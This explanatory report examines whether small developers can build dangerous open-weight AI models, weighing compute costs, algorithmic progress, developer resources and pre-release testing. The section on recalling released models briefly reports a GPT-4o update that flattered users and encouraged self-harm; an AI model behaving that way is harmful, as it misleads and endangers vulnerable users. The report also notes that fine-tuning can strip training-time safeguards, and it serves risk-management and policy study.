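# Can Small Developers Produce Dangerous Open-Weight AI Models?

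## What the question means: open weights, small developers and testing before release

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes weights as "numerical parameters". Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface (API).

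An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few well-known models meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data makes little difference to safety, because the weights alone contain the model's abilities.

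The abilities of open-weight models now trail those of the best closed models only slightly. In July 2026, Hedlin reports, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag for cyber skills at four to seven months, measured from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. Large developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that give substantial help with serious harm, such as autonomous network intrusion or biological weapons work. A small developer (a company, academic group or community with few staff and a budget far below a leading laboratory's) has little means of doing the same. Whether that matters depends partly on whether small developers can produce such capabilities.

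### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version gave sycophantic answers and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Every user reached the model through OpenAI's servers, so the correction applied to all of them at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

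The developer of a served model can update its safety filters, cut off a user, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that all of these options disappear once the weights are public. The developer can still release a patched version, but it helps only if the people running the old one choose to switch, and someone who wants the flaw has no reason to. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it does not prevent the model from running, and Lambert notes that courts have hardly tested the custom licences on open models.

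Developers of closed models use several safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an expert group that Yoshua Bengio chairs, groups these into measures taken during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. A developer who releases a model openly gives up control over deployment and monitoring. Only the safeguards added in training remain, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo these in any model.

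This is why testing before release matters more for open weights. If the developer of a served model misses something, it can still act on the first reports of problems. For an open-weight model, the last test before release is the last one whose results can keep the model out of circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make two recommendations in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Developers should treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level than they would for a served model, because the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody can interrupt. They should also test what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by training them further, since the released model will be only one of many versions.

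A developer can do the second of these by worst-case fine-tuning, which means training its own model towards harmful tasks before release and measuring how capable it becomes. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published with gpt-oss in August 2025, is the best-known example. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

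Releasing a model in stages gives its developer some extra time to learn about it before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete.

### How developers make a model

Making a model starts with pre-training, usually the most expensive stage. The developer begins with random weights and a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token at each position, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.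 The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

*Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes post-training as honing an existing model for human use. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Distillation, which can be used in pre-training or post-training, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further in any of these ways to produce a derivative model.

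The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes. A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

People often write this as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. N counts only active parameters because many large models now use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network.

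Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American start-up Arcee AI, is an example. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and Arcee pre-trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the figure about thirtyfold.

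*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model at the other end of the scale, which one person built in his evenings. It has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 65 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 900 times less than Trinity Large. It scored 0.384 on CORE, a composite test for base models, compared with 0.257 for OpenAI's GPT-2.

The rule covers a single pre-training run, so it leaves out post-training, failed attempts and the smaller models a team trains first to check its methods. Arcee trained two such models on 10 trillion tokens each. By the same rule, together they used almost a fifth as much compute as the main run.

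### What "small" can mean

People call a developer small when it has few staff, little money, little compute or little capacity to test its models. These often go together, but not always, and much of the disagreement about small developers comes from switching between these meanings of "small".

A developer with few staff can still have a large computing budget. In October 2026 the Silicon Valley laboratory Mirendil announced that one researcher, working with AI agents, had pre-trained a model for writing code in three and a half months. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, reports that the agents did over 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging, and that the model's average result on seven code repositories outside the training data was second only to that of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. But the computing bill was just under $10 million, far more than most university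 groups could pay. Similarly, a laboratory of a few hundred people is small beside Google but may have a very large computing budget.

Arcee was small financially, with $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own models. Garfinkle contrasts this with the conventional wisdom that a new model costs billions. Arcee spent about $20 million on four models, including Trinity Large. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, adds that this sum covers salaries, data and operations as well as computing. Arcee also had help from two other companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, whose engineers are among the contributors to the technical report. By September 2026 Arcee was no longer small financially, as investors valued it at more than $1 billion.

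Some developers get compute without buying it, so a small budget does not always mean little compute. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives the smaller example of a team that gets 100 H100 chips for three months through a research grant or a company's spare capacity. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption, the team would have about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A group with almost no budget of its own would then have roughly a quarter of the compute used to pre-train Trinity Large.

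Testing capacity is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because it depends on specialists, and a developer can bring those in from outside too. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes what the company, a start-up founded in 2025, did before releasing its Inkling models. It ran its own evaluations, commissioned a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, and gave early access to four outside organisations, one of which (FAR.AI) looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Another company could have the chips to train a model of the same size but no one on its staff or among its contacts who can do this work, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two companies apart. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research agenda, says that a look at popular recent releases found little consistent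 reporting on what their developers had or had not done.

### Three routes to a capable model

A small developer might try to train a model from scratch that comes near the frontier, the highest capability of any publicly available model at the time. This takes the most compute, though the amount is changing quickly. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a strong open-weight base model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP and roughly $0.5 million of compute.

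The developer might instead copy capability from a stronger model by distillation. This requires the stronger model's outputs but not its weights, so it works with closed models as well as open ones. Many developers combine distillation with training from scratch, but Mirendil used neither distillation nor synthetic data, which makes its model an unusually clean example of what a tiny team can do without copying from a stronger model.

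A small developer might instead extend a model that someone else has released. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) gives the commercial case for this. Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to lawyers, paid so much for AI models that its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3. Arcee also started by adapting other developers' models, before it trained any itself.

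Extending an existing model takes much less compute than pre-training one. By the 6ND rule, fine-tuning Trinity Large on a billion tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 1/17,000 of what its pre-training took. Reinforcement learning can take much more compute than that, but the developer still starts with everything the model gained from the original pre-training.

### The testing gap and three views of it

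The testing gap is the difference between how much testing an irreversible release needs and how much its developer can do. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, so a hobbyist with a model like Vergnes's may be unable to do any testing and still have almost no gap. The gap is wide when a developer has enough compute, or a good enough starting model, to reach serious capabilities but has nobody to test for them.

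Part of the gap affects developers of all sizes. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", a remark that Zhang quotes. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Small developers face the same problem and also lack people, money and access.

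How much the small developer's share matters is where opinions divide.

On one view, only well-funded firms can produce dangerous open-weight models, because training a model near the frontier takes more money, chips and expertise than a small developer can gather. If so, the tests that small developers skip would rarely have found anything.

Others think small teams will also be able to build dangerous models as training methods improve and AI agents take over much of the engineering. If so, these teams will release some of the models that most need testing, even though they are the developers least able to test them.

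A third position is that the original release matters more than who modifies the model, because anyone can get a capable model once a large developer publishes its weights. On this view, a small developer's derivative is a concern only for its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

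## The view that only well-funded firms can produce such models

People who hold this view reason that dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, and that small developers can't raise enough money to make one. The second claim is easier to check. If both are true, governments need to watch only a few rich companies.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

None of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 came from a financially small developer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, made the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026), Moonshot reportedly closed a $500 million funding round in December 2025 and was soon raising more at a valuation of $4.8 billion. Those sums are small compared with OpenAI's resources, but the $500 million round alone was more than sixteen times what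 Arcee had in the bank when it decided to train its own models.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total size, 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Hugging Face). Moonshot produced it by giving K3 a large amount of further reinforcement learning, and about 104 billion of its parameters are active for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so an ordinary desktop computer cannot run the model.

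Two of the largest American technology companies released open-weight models in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) rated it well above any earlier American open model but behind Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon had put the team together eleven months earlier, according to Faisal's *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026). A new team can evidently get close to the frontier in under a year with Amazon's money and in-house chips.

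The other two models in the table below are DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Large 4, from the Paris company Mistral. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and The Next Web put Large 4 at 1 trillion in October 2026.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far behind each major release was on the day its weights became public, using scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Ergo was 175 days behind. Older releases fall in the same range. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

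The table also gives the DeepSWE scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. DeepSWE is a public coding benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 71.3.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active per token | Lag at release | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (start-up, Beijing) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 64 days | 77.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | – | 95 days | – |
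| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 175 days | 74.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI (China) | – | – | – | 69.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (Paris) | 1 trillion | – | – | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | – | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | – | – | – |

Raschka's lags probably understate the gap in capability between developers, because he could count only models that the public can use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's internal capability index, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4.

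### Why a tenfold gap in compute is hard to close

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, examines whether companies that spend so much less can catch up by using their chips more efficiently. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If a new method halves the compute that both need, the richer company can still do ten times as much.

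Poorer companies might invent better methods, because they have to be economical and they lose less when a risky idea fails in a small training run. DeepSeek has come up with several methods that Epoch admires. But inventing methods takes compute too. A researcher has to train models to see whether a new idea works, and then train bigger ones to see whether it still works at scale. Epoch finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas, including the transformer design behind today's language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so the companies with the most chips benefit most from them.

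Researchers tend to go to the companies that pay more. According to Epoch, a junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a two-to-one difference after adjusting for purchasing power. The richer companies also give each researcher more computing power. *Kimi K3*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes his visit to Moonshot, where people were shocked when he suggested, half-jokingly, that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top-end chips for experiments.

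Copying costs less than inventing, and developers do copy. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Ideas spread in both directions, and they spread most easily from companies that publish their models and methods, which tend to be the poorer ones. Even a company that copied perfectly would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could take working methods from others.

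Distillation is the only shortcut that favours companies that are behind, and Epoch guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute "probably can't fully make up" the difference, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough.

Kimi K3, released three months later, tested this argument. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Lambert wrote that Moonshot was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on "far, far fewer resources". Moonshot said K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2, and credited new architecture and better training and data recipes. Lambert offers two further explanations. Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve, so more of their chips can go to training, and catching up with a known result costs less than producing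 a new one.

Moonshot had a small fraction of the leaders' resources, yet K3 put it only about three months behind them, which shows that a company can have far less compute and still be close to the frontier. This is consistent with Epoch's claim, which is about matching or passing the leaders, since Moonshot did neither. Epoch's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the richest companies to stay ahead, but a much weaker reason to expect everyone else to be far behind.

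Moonshot is also far from small. The grant-funded team from the previous section has about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300 times less than the 10²⁶ threshold American law uses to define a frontier model. Epoch's reasons for doubting that efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap in compute apply much more strongly to a 300-fold gap.

### What the final training run costs

A rough calculation shows how much money these amounts of compute represent. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as before, and that an hour of its time costs $2 to $3. Both figures are assumptions. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes:

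10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million to $210 million. Finishing it in three months would take about 32,000 chips working together. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a tenth as much, about $14 million to $21 million, and needs about 3,200 chips to finish in the same time.

The same method gives a rough pre-training cost for the leading open-weight models. By the 6ND rule, a model with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters needs about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens of pre-training, which costs $0.9 million to $1.3 million. If the developer used 17 trillion tokens, as Arcee did for Trinity Large, pre-training would take about 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $15 million to $22 million. A start-up with ordinary venture funding could afford this, though almost no university group could.

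The final run is only part of a company's costs, however. The calculation omits failed runs, salaries, data and preliminary experiments, which cost MiniMax and Zhipu more than their final runs. Lambert mentions data budgets of a billion dollars at Anthropic, several times the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Pre-training Arcee's Trinity Large would cost $2 million to $3 million at the assumed prices, but the company spent about $20 million in all on its four models.

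The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic would make each operation cheaper. But a newcomer may be unable to rent 32,000 well-connected chips at the going rate, and US export controls make this even harder for a Chinese company.

### Many small gains and private data

Money might also matter more over time because of how developers now improve models. In his newsletter essay *What comes next with open models* (2026), Lambert argues that a frontier developer gets ahead by combining many small and medium-sized improvements, each of which depends on good infrastructure, so a rival could not catch up by copying any single one. In his view, the developer has to keep expanding its efforts without letting quality slip, and taking part at a high level costs billions of dollars.

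The training material is also changing. Early language models learned mostly from public web pages, which anyone could collect, and developers could make much progress in programming with public code from GitHub. Lambert expects the next gains to come in specialised work such as law and health care, where the useful data is held by institutions that are costly to deal with, not on the public web. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning in elaborate practice environments, which they can keep private, and competitors can learn little about these environments from a model's answers alone.

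Lambert concluded from this, in the first half of 2026, that the gap between open and closed models was more likely to grow than to shrink. So far, public measurements have mostly shown it shrinking. In that essay he put open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, but after K3 he thought the gap was more like 3 to 5 months. Mozilla's September 2026 analysis found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

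But Lambert also warned that public benchmarks miss much of what the best closed models can do, and Amazon's figures for Ergo support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, by 77.9 to 75.2. But on very long, unpublished programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, Ergo 20.5 and K3.1 Pro 13.1. Amazon designed this test and its own model scored highest among the open ones, so the ranking of the open models should be treated with some caution. The choice of tasks is much less likely to explain the closed model's lead of more than 50 points.

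The best open-weight models score far below the newest closed models on these long tasks, but they may not be far behind in time. They had already passed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 7.3 and 5.7 and which Amazon counts as the previous generation of closed models. If private data and long experience are holding open models back on this kind of work, they are doing so by about one generation.

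### Rules for rich companies

If only rich companies can make dangerous models, lawmakers could regulate only those companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for something close to this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under what they call entity-based regulation, rules apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as very high spending on AI research and development. The usual alternative is to regulate individual models, typically those whose training compute passes some threshold.

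The approach has practical advantages. A company's yearly spending is easier to establish than the compute behind one model, especially when that model went through several rounds of training. The rules can also cover a company's conduct before it releases a model, such as how it protects its weights or uses unreleased models in its own research. They also exempt small developers, so a university group would not need a compliance department.

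That exemption is safe only if smaller firms cannot produce such models, and much depends on where lawmakers set the limit. If they had set it at $1 billion of spending a year, Moonshot might have fallen below it while building K3, judging by its reported funding. An American rule based on company size would also do little to constrain Chinese developers, however large they are. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before Meta and the American start-up Reflection released theirs in October 2026.

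### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from one of the well-funded firms. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's proposal that companies pace their progress using pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. His response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), included Anthropic's own loss figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

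In many cases the models used "considerably less", according to a passage from the announcement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. At the prices assumed above, the computing for most of the year's Claude models therefore cost less than $140 million to $210 million each, and for some much less.

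Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model. His co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that, in that case, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

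The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is compatible with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He considers a case in which the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $420 million to $630 million at the prices above. If the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, a developer who had them could match that model with 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an outsider's guess, but it suggests that the strongest models still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that the cost of matching any particular one falls quickly.

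The disclosure most undermines laws that use compute to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold, so several of the leading models of 2026 would fall below it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. The disclosure is less of a problem for entity-based rules, because Anthropic is a very large company however little compute each model takes.

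Defenders of the view can point out that a model may be expensive to develop even if its final training run is cheap. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because Anthropic needs huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On this reading, the company spends its money learning how to train a strong model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small developer without that knowledge would need far more compute to match it.

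This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the view depend on a shortage of knowledge rather than a shortage of chips. A shortage of knowledge keeps small developers out only until the methods spread through publications, departing staff or independent rediscovery, whereas a shortage of chips keeps them out for as long as chips are expensive. A developer who had the methods could skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that would cost $14 million to $21 million, about what Arcee spent on its four models.

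## The view that small teams can get there

People who expect small developers to produce dangerous models point to the falling cost of reaching any given level of capability. A team that can't afford to build today's best model may be able to afford an equally good one in a few years, and if today's best model is dangerous, that one will be too. On this view, small developers can reach a dangerous level without ever overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic, and the main uncertainty is how long that will take.

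### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This required comparing models from different years, which is hard because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A single scale was possible because enough models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

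They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A year of improvement in methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

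If chip prices stay the same, a capability that takes $100 million of compute today will take about $17 million in one year, $3 million in two and $500,000 in three. A developer with $20 million for compute would wait about 11 months for it, and one with $1 million about two and a half years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the estimate of k differs between Llama generations. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold one. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 million capability would still cost $13 million after two years, and the developer with $20 million would wait about 19 months.

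As before, these prices cover only the final training run, and they assume that the better methods spread to newcomers.

### Why a large budget might buy less over time

The falling-cost argument gives small developers yesterday's capabilities. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that small developers will end up almost level with the leaders. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training and never increases its budget. They use a published scaling law that relates compute C to loss (lower is better):

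loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The meek developer's $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. Each year, cheaper chips (1.4-fold) and better algorithms (2.8-fold) multiply the effective compute that $1,000 buys by 3.9. The leader starts at the same point and benefits from the same improvements, but also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows fourteenfold a year.

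With these numbers, the gap in loss grows at first and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending roughly 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million a run against the meek developer's $1,000, and the gap has shrunk to about 0.09.

This result depends on both developers training their models to predict the same fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that human text does not contain, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models trained with these methods. This is a serious reservation in 2026 because leading developers rely heavily on both.

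A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in ability. When the three researchers considered tasks that need several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer for tasks with more steps. They add that a slight edge can decide who wins a contest. Breaking into a defended network takes many steps and is also a contest, so small developers would probably catch up later there than on ordinary benchmarks.

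Their data on real models supports only part of the argument. The best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run had closed much of the gap with the best models overall. For models trained with little compute, which they had to estimate roughly from parameter counts, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing.

### Whether efficiency gains favour the largest runs

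Both calculations use the same rate of algorithmic progress for every developer. If better methods help large training runs more than small ones, both overestimate what small developers can achieve.

Later in 2025, Gundlach, Lynch, Thompson and four more colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025). They trained small language models with and without particular innovations from the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas the accepted estimate for all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

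They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable model's training run in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain was only about twentyfold. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones.

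This is a problem for the *Meek Models* argument. In the extreme case where the meek developer benefits from cheaper chips but not from better algorithms, the same formula gives a loss gap of about 0.49 after ten years, more than five times the original figure.

It weakens the falling-cost argument less. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of five on a small run and by a factor of fifty on a run the size of a frontier model's. Any developer would then need only a fiftieth of the compute to match that frontier model, even though the leader would benefit more by applying the method to an even larger run.

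The small runs in these experiments also used far less compute than a small company would use to train a model. Arcee's Trinity Large used about 100 times more compute than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues find very large gains. Even Vergnes's $998 hobby model used about a ninth of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 150,000 times more than a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for bigger runs are extrapolations, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything since 2023. Even so, the results imply a difficulty for small teams, because a method that helps only at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. A team that can run only small experiments is therefore unlikely to discover such a method and will depend on others to publish it.

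### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two simultaneous effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford any given capability (the access effect), and each developer can get more from its existing budget (the performance effect). Existing capabilities therefore spread while the developers with the largest budgets reach new ones first. Unlike the *Meek Models* argument, theirs assumes that extra compute keeps giving developers a meaningful advantage.

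Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their estimates suggest that a developer whose compute never grew would gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods alone, so it would improve quickly but still fall further behind the frontier each year.

The table shows roughly how long, at the same rates, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would take to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

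| Developer's compute | At sixfold a year | At 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Trinity Large) | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (100 H100 chips for three months) | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |

A delay of two to six years is more reassuring for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, defenders can use newer models to find and fix weaknesses before the older capability spreads. But a model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

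### How Arcee trained Trinity Large

Arcee is the best-documented recent case of a small company training a large model from scratch. Until mid-2025, it was still adapting other developers' models and could do its work on 64 H100 chips. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, says in the interview accompanying Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that the company then committed 65% to 70% of its capital to its own models and largely stopped pursuing revenue. Thirteen people worked on the models every day.

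Arcee had a lot of outside help. The technical report credits 29 people at Arcee, essentially the whole company, and another 37 at its two partners. DatologyAI prepared the training data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, code and scientific material. Prime Intellect ran the chips.

Arcee also borrowed heavily from published research. The team spent about two months choosing a design, looking for methods that another laboratory had already used successfully. It chose a training algorithm called Muon partly because Moonshot had just used it for a Kimi model, and it adapted DeepSeek's method for sharing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts network. Arcee had a competitive base model about six months after it started. On these points the knowledge it needed was already public, which counts against the argument that a shortage of knowledge keeps small developers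 out.

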